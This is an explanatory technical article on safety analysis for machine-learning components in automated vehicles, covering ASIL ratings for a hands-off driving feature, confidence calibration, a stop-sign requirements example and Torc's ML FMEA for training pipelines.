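The QM rating is also borderline, because raising any one of the three classes by one step in the ASIL table from the first section would change it.

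| Assumption | Classes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| As Abbaspour and colleagues rate it | S2, E2, C2 | QM |
| Drivers find the error hard to control | S2, E2, C3 | A |
| The situation is more common | S2, E3, C2 | A |
| The crash is life-threatening, survival uncertain | S3, E2, C2 | A |
| Harder to control and more common | S2, E3, C3 | B |

The case for C3 comes from the paper itself. Its hazard analysis assigns QM partly because the driver is responsible for activating the feature on a suitable road, but Abbaspour and colleagues later argue that hands-off driving undermines this safeguard. If drivers often can't tell that the road is unsuitable and have their hands off the wheel when the car drifts, C2 seems optimistic. A team would need trials with ordinary drivers to settle the question.

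Exposure depends on where people drive. The average driver may rarely use a road beside a motorway, but for some it may be part of their daily commute. Putze and colleagues add that an automated system can change its own exposure, for example through the routes it plans.

Severity could be higher too. Becker and colleagues left out head-on crashes, except in reversible lanes, because their feature runs only on divided highways. The wrong road may have no barrier, and Abbaspour and colleagues' cause tree includes collisions with oncoming traffic. An analysis that assumes the car is always inside its operational design domain can miss the worst result of leaving it. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, ISO 21448 explicitly extends the search for hazards beyond the domain.

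An ASIL A rating would add a safety goal and more protection against faults. It wouldn't make a fault-free model better at distinguishing the two roads, so the team would need the ISO 21448 assessment with or without that rating.

### "And" or "or"

The paper is inconsistent about when that assessment is necessary. Its summary of ISO 21448 and its conclusion say that severity *or* controllability must be above zero. Two other passages say *and*, as does the paper's assessment table, which gives "since C > 0 and S > 0" as the reason for the residual risk assessment.

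Other readings of the standard support "and". Putze and colleagues report that a team needs an acceptance criterion unless either class is zero, and that it must document its evidence for a zero. Betschinske and colleagues describe the same rule, as do Becker and colleagues. The choice doesn't affect the wrong-road case, because both classes are 2.

The slip leads Abbaspour and colleagues to wrongly conclude that a hazard with severity *or* controllability in class 1 never receives an ASIL. This is true only if both are in class 1. For example, a life-threatening hazard in a common situation is rated ASIL B even if drivers can control it easily (S3, E4, C1).

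### From one requirement to nine

To reduce the assumed risk, Abbaspour and colleagues require the car to use diverse ways to sense whether it is inside the permitted area. This is a requirement for the vehicle, and a developer can't train or test a model against it directly. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the next step. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that this standard extends the ISO 26262 development process by allocating safety requirements to the AI system, with feedback to the surrounding system if the AI can't meet them. That paper's example, a model that estimates a battery's charge, has no complex sensors and so needs only these two standards. The wrong-road case also needs ISO 21448.

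Abbaspour and colleagues derive the requirements in six steps.

| Step | Starting point | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicle requirement | Combine at least GPS, camera and radar |
| 2 | Desired properties of the AI | Lose less than 1% accuracy when GPS is 5 m off, images are noisy or the weather is moderately bad; classify at least 99% correctly, with at most one false classification in ten hours; differ by no more than 2% between types of area and between wet and dry roads |
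| 3 | Safety analysis | Compute a confidence score at least five times a second; if it falls below 0.80, alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds |
| 4 | Known weaknesses | Check the sensors every ten minutes; slow to 10 km/h if the position drifts more than 3 m in 30 seconds |
| 5 | Measures inside and outside the car | Adjust the weight of a sensor that stops delivering data; reduce speed if combined confidence stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds; update the map daily |
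| 6 | All of the above | A list of nine requirements |

The steps are useful as prompts, since each one leads to requirements that the others might miss. But the resulting list fits the original hazard poorly. None of the nine requirements specifies how confident the model must be before the car offers the feature. The rule about 0.80 requires a driver alert and a slowdown, which only help once the car is driving itself. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend elsewhere that the logic should above all avoid false reports of being inside the domain, but the accuracy requirement treats those reports and needless refusals alike.

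Using three sensors may also help less than it seems. On a road that closely resembles a motorway, the camera detects similar lanes and the radar similar barriers. If the GPS position is also slightly wrong, all three can give the same wrong answer. The sensor check tolerates a GPS drift of up to 10 metres, which could be enough to put the car's estimated position on a parallel road. At 100 km/h, the car covers almost 17 km between checks.

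A better second source would detect features that differ between the roads, such as motorway signs, junctions or cyclists. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general models that process images and text could recognise such features without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 features, including signs, road markings and weather. Each image shows its feature clearly, and the classification test measures only how often a model finds it. The test doesn't measure how often a model reports a motorway feature that isn't there, which matters more in the wrong-road case.

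Some countermeasures create new hazards. A car that slows to 10 km/h because its estimated position has drifted by 3 metres could cause a rear-end collision if it is actually on a motorway. The team would have to assess unintended slowing as a separate hazard, and a stricter confidence threshold would make such slowing more frequent.

The two confidence rules also overlap. If they refer to the same score, the car has already alerted the driver and started to slow at 0.80, so it's unclear what the rule at 0.75 adds. If they refer to different scores, the list should define both.

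### What the numbers allow

Five outputs a second is 180,000 in ten hours. The requirement's 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the requirement also allows only one false classification. If each output counts separately, the second limit is 1,800 times stricter, so the first is redundant.

The limits are compatible if a false classification means an unbroken run of wrong outputs, but then a single run could last 1,800 outputs, or six minutes, and still meet both. At 100 km/h, the car would travel 10 km on the wrong road in that time. A usable requirement would limit both the number and the length of these runs, much as the error patterns in the previous section did for missed frames.

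An average of 99 percent can also hide the failure completely. If roads that resemble a motorway make up 0.5 percent of the test data, a model that gets every one of them wrong can still be right 99.5 percent of the time. The requirement to perform equally well in different areas doesn't help, because it compares urban, suburban and rural roads, not motorways and their lookalikes. The team would need a separate limit for lookalikes.

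The paper also gives an example target for the whole vehicle, at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At an assumed 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. To meet the target, no more than one error in 1,000 may become an undesired event. Putze and colleagues describe how an appendix to ISO 21448 works out such limits:

tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour = accepted rate of harm ÷ share of cases that end in harm

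The share is itself a product of several probabilities. With invented values, it might look like this for the wrong road:

| What has to happen after the error | Assumed share |
|---|---|
| The driver accepts the offer | 1 in 5 |
| The feature meets something it can't handle before the error ends | 1 in 10 |
| The driver fails to correct the car in time | 1 in 20 |
| All three | 1 in 1,000 |

These values just meet the target. If drivers relax and fail to correct the car one time in five, the rate of undesired events is four times too high. It is five times too high if the feature is already running when the car leaves the motorway, because the driver no longer has to accept an offer. If each of the 1,800 wrong outputs allowed by the 99 percent limit were a separate error, only one in 1.8 million could become an event if the target is to be met.

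The answer also depends on what counts as an undesired event. Abbaspour and colleagues mention both collisions and unsafe exits from the permitted area. If driving hands-off on the wrong road counts by itself, the second and third rows no longer apply, and the rate is 200 times the target.

Every row in such a table needs evidence. Putze and colleagues warn that the shares depend on the particular system and on one another, so figures from an older car may not apply to a newer one. For example, a driver who has accepted hundreds of correct offers may watch the road less closely. The third row is close to a controllability rating, and the rows together give a rough measure of the model's influence.

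Direct proof is expensive. Betschinske and colleagues give the distance a car has to drive without a single event to support a limit:

distance = −ln(accepted chance of passing a car that is too dangerous) ÷ allowed rate

With an accepted chance of 5 percent, a limit of one event per million kilometres requires about 3 million event-free kilometres. A limit of one error per 1,000 km requires only 3,000. Testing for errors therefore takes much less driving, but the test has to include many roads that could be mistaken for a motorway, because a test car that stays on real motorways could cover 3 million kilometres without encountering the problem.

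Abbaspour and colleagues suggest that developers respond to each failed test by tightening the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and then measuring again. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the team has to start a new test after a failure, because extending the old one raises the chance of passing an unsafe system by luck.

### What a confidence of 0.80 means

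A higher threshold helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so out of 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.80, about 80 should be correct. If only 50 are correct, the model is overconfident.

Training doesn't guarantee calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared an early image classifier with a more modern one. The early classifier's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the modern one was more accurate but much too confident. A common fix, temperature scaling, adjusts all of a model's confidence scores with a single number. Developers fit this number on validation data kept separate from the training and test data.

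Researchers often summarise the mismatch as expected calibration error. They group the outputs by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups. Suppose a model is right in 99 percent of 900 outputs with confidence 0.99, but in only half of 100 outputs with confidence 0.80. The error is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03

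This looks small, but the model is badly wrong at the threshold. A team should therefore check calibration near the threshold as well as on average.

Calibration can also change with the weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested object detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes. Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from about 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. Calibration error stayed low for detectors from the YOLO family, but their accuracy score fell by more than half at night. Calibration error covers only the objects a detector reports, not the ones it misses.

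Temperature scaling, the usual way to correct a model's confidence, becomes less reliable in new conditions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that even after temperature scaling, calibration error rose for all the models it tested when the images differed from the training data. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) describes a method that lowers confidence when the camera image or the car's motion looks unusual. On a small test car, it cut calibration error from 0.184 to 0.116, which is still large. Such a method might not detect anything unusual about a road that merely looks like a motorway.

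A threshold of 0.80 would be lenient even if the model were perfectly calibrated, because the car would be outside its permitted area one time in five at that score. If each output counts separately, one second at the threshold produces five outputs and, on average, one error, which is the whole allowance for ten hours. To stay within that allowance, the model would need far higher confidence almost all the time.

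It is possible to work out the trade-off that a threshold implies. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, do this for object detectors by choosing how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed object. The same reasoning applies to hands-off driving. If continuing on the wrong road is L times as bad as interrupting the feature needlessly, the car should continue only when

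confidence ≥ L ÷ (L + 1)

A threshold of 0.80 corresponds to L = 4, and 0.85 to a little under 6. Most people would say that driving hands-off on an unsuitable road is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary request to take the wheel. If it were 1,000 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.999. But very high thresholds need even better calibration, because a small error in the confidence score makes a large difference to the risk.

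Taylor and colleagues' results also show why a threshold chosen in one condition may fail in another. They set one on clear days so that a detector would miss no more than 20 percent of objects. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent. Separate thresholds for night scenes brought the misses back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. These results are for object detection, not road recognition, but the hands-off model also has to work both day and night.

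The proposed car also changes how much weight it gives each sensor when one of them fails, so a score of 0.80 from GPS, camera and radar may not mean the same as 0.80 from camera and radar alone. The team would have to check calibration for each combination of sensors the car may use.

### Deriving requirements for stop signs

Hawkins (2025) works through a similar derivation for the British standards body BSI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The model finds traffic signs in camera images and passes their type and position to the software that decides how the car drives. The example concentrates on stop signs, where a miss can send the car into a junction and a false detection can cause a rear-end collision.

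Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. This limit and the number of signs the car is expected to pass give the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate, the decision software, and the car's speed and brakes then determine how early and how often the model has to detect each sign.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | A permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
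| AI system | Detect a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of images |
| AI system | Where there is no stop sign, avoid reporting one in more than 99% of images |
| AI system | Place the sign within 1.2 m of its true position |
| Model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness and with damaged or partly hidden signs |
| Data | Use representative images, accurate labels, equal numbers of each sign and every viable combination of conditions |

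This derivation is easier to follow than the one for hands-off driving, because the requirements for the AI system come from what the car needs to stop. The 80-metre distance is plausible, since a car braking gently at 2 m/s² with no delay can stop within it from about 64 km/h. But Hawkins never gives the permissible number of misses, so a reader can't check whether 95 percent is enough. A model that misses 5 percent of the images of every sign meets the requirement, and the car will probably still stop each time. But a model that misses every image of one sign in 20 also meets it, and the car may run that sign.

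The 1 percent limit on false detections would allow 360 false stop signs an hour, assuming ten images a second. This would be tolerable only if the decision software waited for several detections before braking, which would leave less time to react to a real sign.

Mean average precision combines missed signs, false signs and inaccurate positions in one score, so strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. Hawkins says developers must justify why a score of 0.90 satisfies all three safety requirements, but doesn't supply the calculation. Taylor and colleagues object that such scores average over many confidence thresholds, while a car has to use a particular one. A team that followed the BSI example would still have to choose a threshold and show that the model meets the requirements at that threshold.

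Unlike the hands-off case, the BSI example includes data and a trained model. The roughly 52,000 images come from Germany, although the car is for British roads. The team removed signs that don't apply in Britain, merged some rare wildlife warnings into one class and added artificial images with heavy rain. Removing German signs doesn't add missing British ones, so this step alone can't satisfy the requirement for equal numbers of every British sign. In the final check, which used artificial haze to simulate fog, the chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

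Hawkins describes only one pass through a process that would normally repeat many times. If the model fails in thick fog, the developers can collect more data, change the design or restrict the car to lighter fog. The last option may be the cheapest, but the car must then detect when the fog is too thick. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from camera images alone and couldn't reliably separate fog from other conditions. Restricting the operational design domain can therefore move the problem from the sign detector to the model that determines whether the car is still inside the domain, which is the kind of model that failed in the hands-off example.

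## Torc's failure analysis of the training pipeline for autonomous trucks

The developers in the BSI example changed their training images in several ways before training the stop-sign model. A mistake in any of these changes could make the model worse, and tests of the finished model might not show which change caused the problem. In April 2025, Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, published a method for finding such mistakes, which it calls the ML FMEA. Five of the six authors worked at Torc and the sixth at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification firm.

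The method adapts process FMEA, which manufacturers use to work out how each production step can go wrong. Torc applies it to the steps that turn driving data into a working model. The lead author, Paul Schmitt, reasoned in Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, an online talk in June 2025, that a good process should produce a good model. Safety standards already ask developers to analyse training. ISO/IEC TR 5469, for example, lists FMEA "at the process level" among its methods, but Torc found little guidance in it on how to do one.

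### Eleven steps and 37 failures

Torc divides model development into eleven steps and lists 37 potential failures. The table gives one for each step.

| Step | One way it can fail | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Collect data requests | Requests come so late that the data show the wrong season | Specify the season, place and time of day |
| 2 Collect data | The data contain too few rare events | Sample a wide variety of scenes |
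| 3 Ingest data | Camera, radar and lidar readings are out of step | Time-stamp and synchronise the readings |
| 4 Validate data | Corrupt records reach the training set | Check the data format automatically |
| 5 Preprocess data | Scripts handle missing values badly | Standardise the cleaning procedures |
| 6 Train model | The model fits its examples too closely | Cross-validate on different parts of the data |
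| 7 Tune model | The chosen settings don't suit new data | Use a separate validation set |
| 8 Analyse model | The team relies on a single metric | Use several metrics and study the errors |
| 9 Deploy model | The model keeps learning in use and picks up an untested error | Switch off learning in use |
| 10 Validate model | The test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent test set |
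| 11 Analyse feedback | Performance declines without anyone noticing | Monitor changes in the data and in safety indicators |

Most of these controls are familiar to machine learning engineers. Torc complains that developers usually apply them after a model has performed badly, instead of going through the whole pipeline in advance.

The list could be most useful for finding the right repair. Co-author Krzysztof Pennar said at the June event that safety analysts often recommend better training data when a model has a weakness. However, the data may be fine, and the people who labelled them may have made a systematic error. Collecting more images and labelling them the same way would then repeat the error.

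### One row of the template

Torc also published a free template with the steps, failure modes, causes and controls already filled in. One of its rows looks like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data processing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce biases |
| Control | Standardise data cleaning procedures |
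| Effect on higher-level system or customer | For the team to fill in |
| Severity, occurrence, detection and risk priority number | For the team to fill in |

Suppose a truck's radar measures the speed of the vehicles ahead but sometimes returns no value for a distant one. A script fills each gap with zero, which is also the correct value for a stopped vehicle. The model may then learn that vehicles with a reading of zero are often moving, and on the road it may brake too late for one that has stopped. A standard data-cleaning procedure could prevent this by requiring a separate code for missing values.

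Some other rows fit together less well. The guide words "incorrect" and "too little" both lead to the failure mode "insufficient data preprocessing", although wrongly scaled data have been processed incorrectly rather than too little. The control for wrong scaling is to automate feature engineering, the creation of new input variables, which would not necessarily correct the scale. For an unsuitable choice of algorithm, the paper suggests tuning the algorithm's settings. Schmitt made a better suggestion at the event, which was to train two or three kinds of model on the same data and compare them. A team that adopts the template should therefore check that each control would stop the cause listed beside it.

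### From a data flaw to a hazard

The radar flaw is dangerous only if the truck's behaviour depends on the model. The completed columns of the template would be the same for all three of these jobs:

| The model's job | Possible effect of the radar flaw |
|---|---|
| It alone decides when to brake | The truck hits a stopped car |
| It shares the decision with a separate lidar system | The truck hits the car only if the lidar system fails too |
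| It selects recordings for future training | Nothing happens on the road at first, but later models may have gaps in their training data |

In the 2025 version, this difference can only be recorded in the general effect column. There is no rating for influence, and the list of failures contains nothing about what else in the truck could correct the model.

Schmitt said at the event that severity scores "cascade down" from the FMEA of the whole system, so data engineers don't have to guess how bad a crash would be. But if the worst effect of the model's errors is a fatal collision, almost every row can inherit a severity of 10, so the scores don't help rank the steps. The first two jobs in the table would also get the same score, despite the lidar. A team could distinguish the two jobs by using the mitigated effect from the handbook's supplement for monitoring and system response, or by recording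 the model's influence in a separate column.

Linking a training flaw to a particular model error often takes guesswork as well. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes a similar step-by-step analysis of model development. Its working group wanted to trace each fault to its consequence for system safety, but found this "intractable in practice" because training is opaque and complex. The group instead assessed how design choices affect confidence in the model.

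The team can partly establish the missing link by experiment, inserting the flaw, retraining the model and counting how often the hazardous error patterns from the Waterloo method occur. This takes at least one training run per flaw, so few teams would do it for all 37, but it seems worthwhile for the handful they are most worried about.

The link between a model's influence and the severity of a hazard is easier to follow when the analysis covers the model's use. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a clinical process in which a model searches a cancer patient's scan for lesions. The model is one of several steps, and the analysis traces each failure to the final outcome. The equivalent for a truck would be an FMEA of the chain from sensor to brakes, which a team needs in addition to the FMEA of the training pipeline.

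The ML FMEA isn't meant to replace hazard analysis. Schmitt introduced it as a way to indicate how much rigour a team needs, but his co-author Bodo Seifert of TÜV Rheinland said later in the event that the FMEA wouldn't help with that. The required rigour comes from the ASIL, and the worksheet can at most help distribute the effort among the steps. Seifert suggested deriving quality targets for the images from the limit for an ASIL D safety goal, ten failures per billion hours. That would be difficult, because the limit in ISO 26262 is for random hardware failures, and a wrong label has no failure rate per hour.

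### The 2026 version

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) extends the pipeline in two places. A new "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before anyone requests data. For the truck, this step would establish that late braking for a stopped car can kill someone. Later rows could refer to that hazard, which would give the severity score a proper source. The step would capture the model's influence only if the team also recorded which other parts of the truck can correct the model, since a vehicle-level hazard analysis doesn't need to include the architecture.

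The second addition, Step 5, covers how developers construct ground truth or reward signals. Ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct, such as image labels. A reward signal is a score for behaviour that the system is trained to increase. The 2025 pipeline has no separate step for either, even though Pennar's best example of a hidden cause was labelling. Reward signals need their own analysis because every record can be correct while the score encourages the wrong behaviour. For example, a walking robot rewarded only for speed may learn to lean so far forward that it falls when someone steps in front of it.

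Schmitt and colleagues illustrate the additions with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. They also introduce severity, occurrence and detection criteria made for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for model development. In the public abstract, they call the method "proven" but don't give the new scales or any measured result from the two applications.

That is a considerable change from a year earlier. The 2025 paper left a demonstration of the method's benefits to future work, and in June 2025 Schmitt described the method as "really conceptual", adding that Torc had spent several months applying it to one of its models. Applying the method to real products can show that teams are able to complete the worksheet, but researchers would need a comparison to show that it improves safety. For example, they could plant the same flaws in two copies of a pipeline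 and give the template to only one of two similar teams.

### Occurrence and detection in a training pipeline

The 2025 template uses the ordinary FMEA scores, including occurrence. Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain* defines occurrence in a process FMEA as the likelihood that the failure mode and its cause are present during production. A factory can estimate this from the share of parts that are defective. iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference* reproduces a traditional AIAG scale based on such defect rates.

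| Score | Failure rate | Score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2 | 5 | 1 in 400 |
| 9 | 1 in 3 | 4 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 3 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 20 | 2 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 80 | 1 | 1 in 1,500,000 |

A training pipeline may produce only a few models a year, and a flaw in one script affects all of them. Suppose a labelling tool marks 2 percent of the pedestrians in night images as background, and the trained model therefore misses one extra pedestrian in 10,000. The team could score this flaw in at least three ways. In each, it would take the higher score when a rate falls between two, as Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* recommends.

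| What the team counts | Rate | Occurrence | Risk priority number with severity 10 and detection 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1 in 50 | 7 | 350 |
| Training runs with the flaw | Every run | 10 | 500 |
| Extra missed pedestrians | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 200 |

All three options are defensible, but a worksheet that mixes them is useless for ranking. Accendo Reliability points out that the score has only a relative meaning. This partly solves the problem, because a team that counts the same thing in every row can still compare the rows. The third option is closest to the harm, but it requires knowing how the flaw affects the model.

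A July 2026 Quality Digest article on AI medical devices suggests basing the occurrence rating on validation results, so that 94 percent accuracy means a failure rate of about 6 percent. This works for the finished model, but in a worksheet for the pipeline it would give every row an 8, whether the row was about late data requests or corrupt files.

Detection is just as hard to score. A factory inspector can measure whether a hole is in the right place, but the wrong labels in the example are harder to find because a test set from the same labelling tool contains the same mistakes. A model that misses those pedestrians then appears correct. Torc lists dependent test data as a failure in step 10, but it also affects the rows for earlier steps. If the final test set isn't independent, every detection score that relies on it is too optimistic.

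*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects to the detection score more generally and questions whether a hazard is less severe just because somebody can detect it. Detection doesn't make a hazard less severe, but it can reduce the risk. If the team finds and corrects the wrong labels before release, no truck drives with the resulting error. The score should therefore reflect both how likely the team is to find the flaw and how likely it is to act on it in time.

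### Multiplying ranks

A pipeline flaw that could cause a fatal crash but is rare and easy to find might score 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection. The risk priority number is the product of these scores, in this case 40. A flaw that makes the truck brake a little unevenly might score 4 on all three, for a product of 64, and would rank above the flaw that could kill someone.

The scores are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not a distance, like places in a race. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy report that itself uses the risk priority number, acknowledges that multiplying such scores has no formal validity. Statements such as "twice the risk" have no formal validity either. On the traditional scale, a failure scored 10 is one and a half times as frequent as one scored 9, while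 a failure scored 3 is ten times as frequent as one scored 2.

The severity scale has a different problem. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, it combines four kinds of effect in one list: annoyances, loss of secondary functions, loss of primary functions, and safety failures. Multiplying by the severity rating assumes a fixed ratio between these effects, but nobody can say how many annoyances equal one safety failure.

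Failures with equal products can differ greatly in severity, as Barsalou's tied rows showed, and in how often they arise. AIAG and VDA (2019) pointed out that a risk priority number of 80 doesn't show which combination of scores produced it. Twenty-one combinations do. For example, one failure might have severity 8, occurrence 2 and detection 5, and another severity 8, occurrence 5 and detection 2. The second arises 375 times as often, and under these scales its better detection won't necessarily make up for that. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), which is about IT security, shows that scenarios with the same product can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

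Adding the scores would put the fatal flaw first, with 14 against 12. ISO 26262 in effect adds scores when it derives an ASIL, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* describes the classes behind that rating as logarithmic. Adding makes some sense there because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. The FMEA scales don't have such even steps, so the better order in this example is partly luck.

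The car industry's main response is Action Priority, the table that gives severity the most weight. Torc cites the handbook that introduced the table but still uses the risk priority number that the handbook dropped. Switching would be easy because both methods use the same severity, occurrence and detection scores. It would also help in the labelling example, where all three possible occurrence scores lead to a High rating, so the team would have to act whichever one it chose.

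But the table doesn't solve the problem of the two flaws, because it rates both Low. It also helps less when every row has a severity of 10. To be sure of examining rare but fatal flaws, a team needs an extra rule, such as reviewing every row with a severity of 9 or 10.

A team that is unsure of a score can also consider several values instead of choosing one. Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment*, mention research that simulates many possible scores for each row and compares the results with the table. Suppose a flaw has severity 10 and detection 4, and the team considers occurrence scores of 3, 4 and 5 equally likely. The rating is Low at 3 and High at 4 and 5. The team should then find out more about occurrence before deciding to do nothing.

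### When raters disagree

The people who score an ML FMEA have very different knowledge. Schmitt said that development teams and safety assessors often misunderstand each other, and hopes that the template will give them a common language. It may do so for failure modes and controls, but the 2025 paper has no worked example with scores, so it provides no evidence that two teams would rate the same pipeline alike.

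Under Mississippi State University's guide, if two scores differ but are in adjacent categories, the team averages them, so a 2 and a 6 become a 4. If they are further apart, the team must discuss them until everybody can accept the result.

The radiotherapy report describes such averages as unjustified, and the traditional occurrence scale shows why. A score of 2 means one failure in 150,000 and a score of 6 means one in 80. The average of these rates is about one in 160, which would score 6. The averaged score of 4 means one in 2,000, a rate about twelve times lower. Scoring by consensus avoids averaging but can hide disagreement. If the labelling specialist says 6 and everyone else says 2, the specialist may know something that the others don't.

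Software can make scoring more consistent. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews several attempts to predict risk priority numbers with machine learning, in areas including food supply and construction. A model trained on past worksheets will tend to give similar flaws similar scores, but it can also reproduce the original raters' mistakes. Oancea and colleagues automate most of the workflow, from recording defects to generating the FMEA report, and use a language model to suggest improvements from a knowledge base prepared by experts. Experts still set the scores, so the automatic lookup of Action Priority prevents errors in reading the table but not in the scores.

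As a simpler remedy, safety engineers could take severity from the hazard analysis, while the people who run each pipeline step score occurrence and detection independently before comparing scores. The team could then record the range of scores along with the final one, and collect more evidence where the range crosses a boundary in the Action Priority table.

### Retraining and outdated scores

Each score applies to a particular pipeline and the model it produced. Torc recommends regular retraining so that models don't become obsolete, but advises against letting a model learn while it is in use, because the truck would then be driving with untested software. This approach requires more rounds of testing and deployment, and each round can make part of the worksheet out of date.

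Detection scores are especially vulnerable to retraining because developers often build tests around the current model's mistakes. If retraining replaces those mistakes with equally dangerous ones, the model may still pass all the old tests. This can happen even when average accuracy improves. For example, a retrained model that corrects 50 errors in a test set and makes 30 new ones is more accurate on average, even if some of the new errors are missed pedestrians.

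Scores can also become invalid when the model stays the same. Torc notes that sensor firmware updates during development can change the data format, which affects ingestion and preprocessing. A software update elsewhere in the truck can change the consequences of an error. In an example from the Waterloo method, a tracker that dropped objects sooner made shorter runs of missed detections dangerous.

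The FMEA standards already require updates. According to Oancea and colleagues, the worksheet is a dynamic document under the AIAG-VDA handbook and changes whenever the design, the process or the customer's requirements do. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) calls the analysis "a dynamic and living process" and applies to software as well as to products and manufacturing. Torc would also have developers return to the template after a failure in the field and add anything that was missing.

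If each of Torc's 37 failures has one row, a complete update means reconsidering 111 scores after every retraining. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* argues that manual reassessment becomes impractical in rapidly changing systems and favours automation. Oancea and colleagues built a system for a car-parts maker that records defective parts from laser cutting and uses their number and two-month trend to trigger further analysis. Such a system suits a factory, where defects are frequent enough to count, but serious errors by an automated truck should be too rare to show within two months that a score was wrong.

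A team can reduce the work by deciding in advance which scores each kind of change affects. A minimum version might look like this:

| Change | Scores to reconsider |
|---|---|
| More training data from new places | Occurrence for data collection and validation; detection for all tests that don't include those places |
| New labelling tool or contractor | Occurrence for labelling; detection wherever the same tool or people label the test data |
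| New sensor firmware | Occurrence and detection for ingestion and preprocessing |
| New model design with the same data | Occurrence and detection for training, tuning and deployment |
| New tracker, brakes or backup sensor with the same model | Severity for every row, starting from the hazard analysis |

The last row is the easiest to overlook, because the engineers who maintain the training pipeline may not hear about a change to the brakes.

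## From error rates to accident risk in emergency braking and BMW's Level 3 system

Better brakes or an extra sensor can make a model's errors less dangerous, but severity ratings and the US military control categories often stay the same. Engineers can measure such changes more finely by treating the model's influence as the probability that a wrong output leads to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle.

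### From a wrong output to a hazard

A simple calculation multiplies four factors:

hazard rate = error rate × chance that the scene makes the error matter × chance that the error passes through the system × chance that no fallback corrects it

The values below are invented, for a camera model that sometimes fails to detect an obstacle.

| Factor | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.01 per hour |
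| The scene makes the error matter | 0.01 |
| The error passes through the tracker and planner | 0.5 |
| No fallback corrects it | 0.1 |
| Hazard rate | 0.000005, or 5 in a million, per hour |

The last three factors multiply to 0.0005, so one wrong output in 2,000 leads to hazardous behaviour. This fraction is the model's influence for one type of error and one hazard. If the fallback failed one time in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the influence would be 100 times lower. To account for severity, the team then multiplies the hazard rate by the chance of a crash and the chance that the crash causes an injury of a given severity, and compares the result with a limit for that severity.

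The multiplication is valid only if each factor is a conditional probability, measured only in cases where the earlier conditions hold. The last factor is therefore how often the fallback fails when the model has already missed something. Suppose fog impairs both the camera and the fallback, so that the fallback fails in 80 percent of these cases instead of 10. The hazard rate in fog is then eight times as high, at 40 in a million per hour, even if the camera makes no more errors than usual. Fog is a common cause, a single condition that makes several safeguards fail at once.

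This is easy to miss in averages. If the car spends 2 percent of its time in fog, the fallback's average failure rate is only about 11 percent. But if half of the camera's errors happen in fog, the fallback fails in 45 percent of the cases where the car needs it, and the true hazard rate is about four times the rate calculated from the average.

Developers can also run such a calculation backwards, as in the hands-off example. With *MTBF Model for AVs*, they can start from an acceptable time between collisions and derive how good perception has to be, or start from measured perception errors and predict the time between collisions. *Self-Driving Car Safety Quantification via Component-Level Analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) uses separate statistics for perception and the driving environment to prove or disprove that an automated braking system is safe. Disproving safety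 can take far less than a million hours of driving. If a car meets an obstacle every hour, its only detector misses one in 100 and nothing else can stop the car, it will collide about once every 100 hours.

The first factor also depends on where and when people drive. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore weights a model's errors by its operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

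### Missed and false braking in SMIRK

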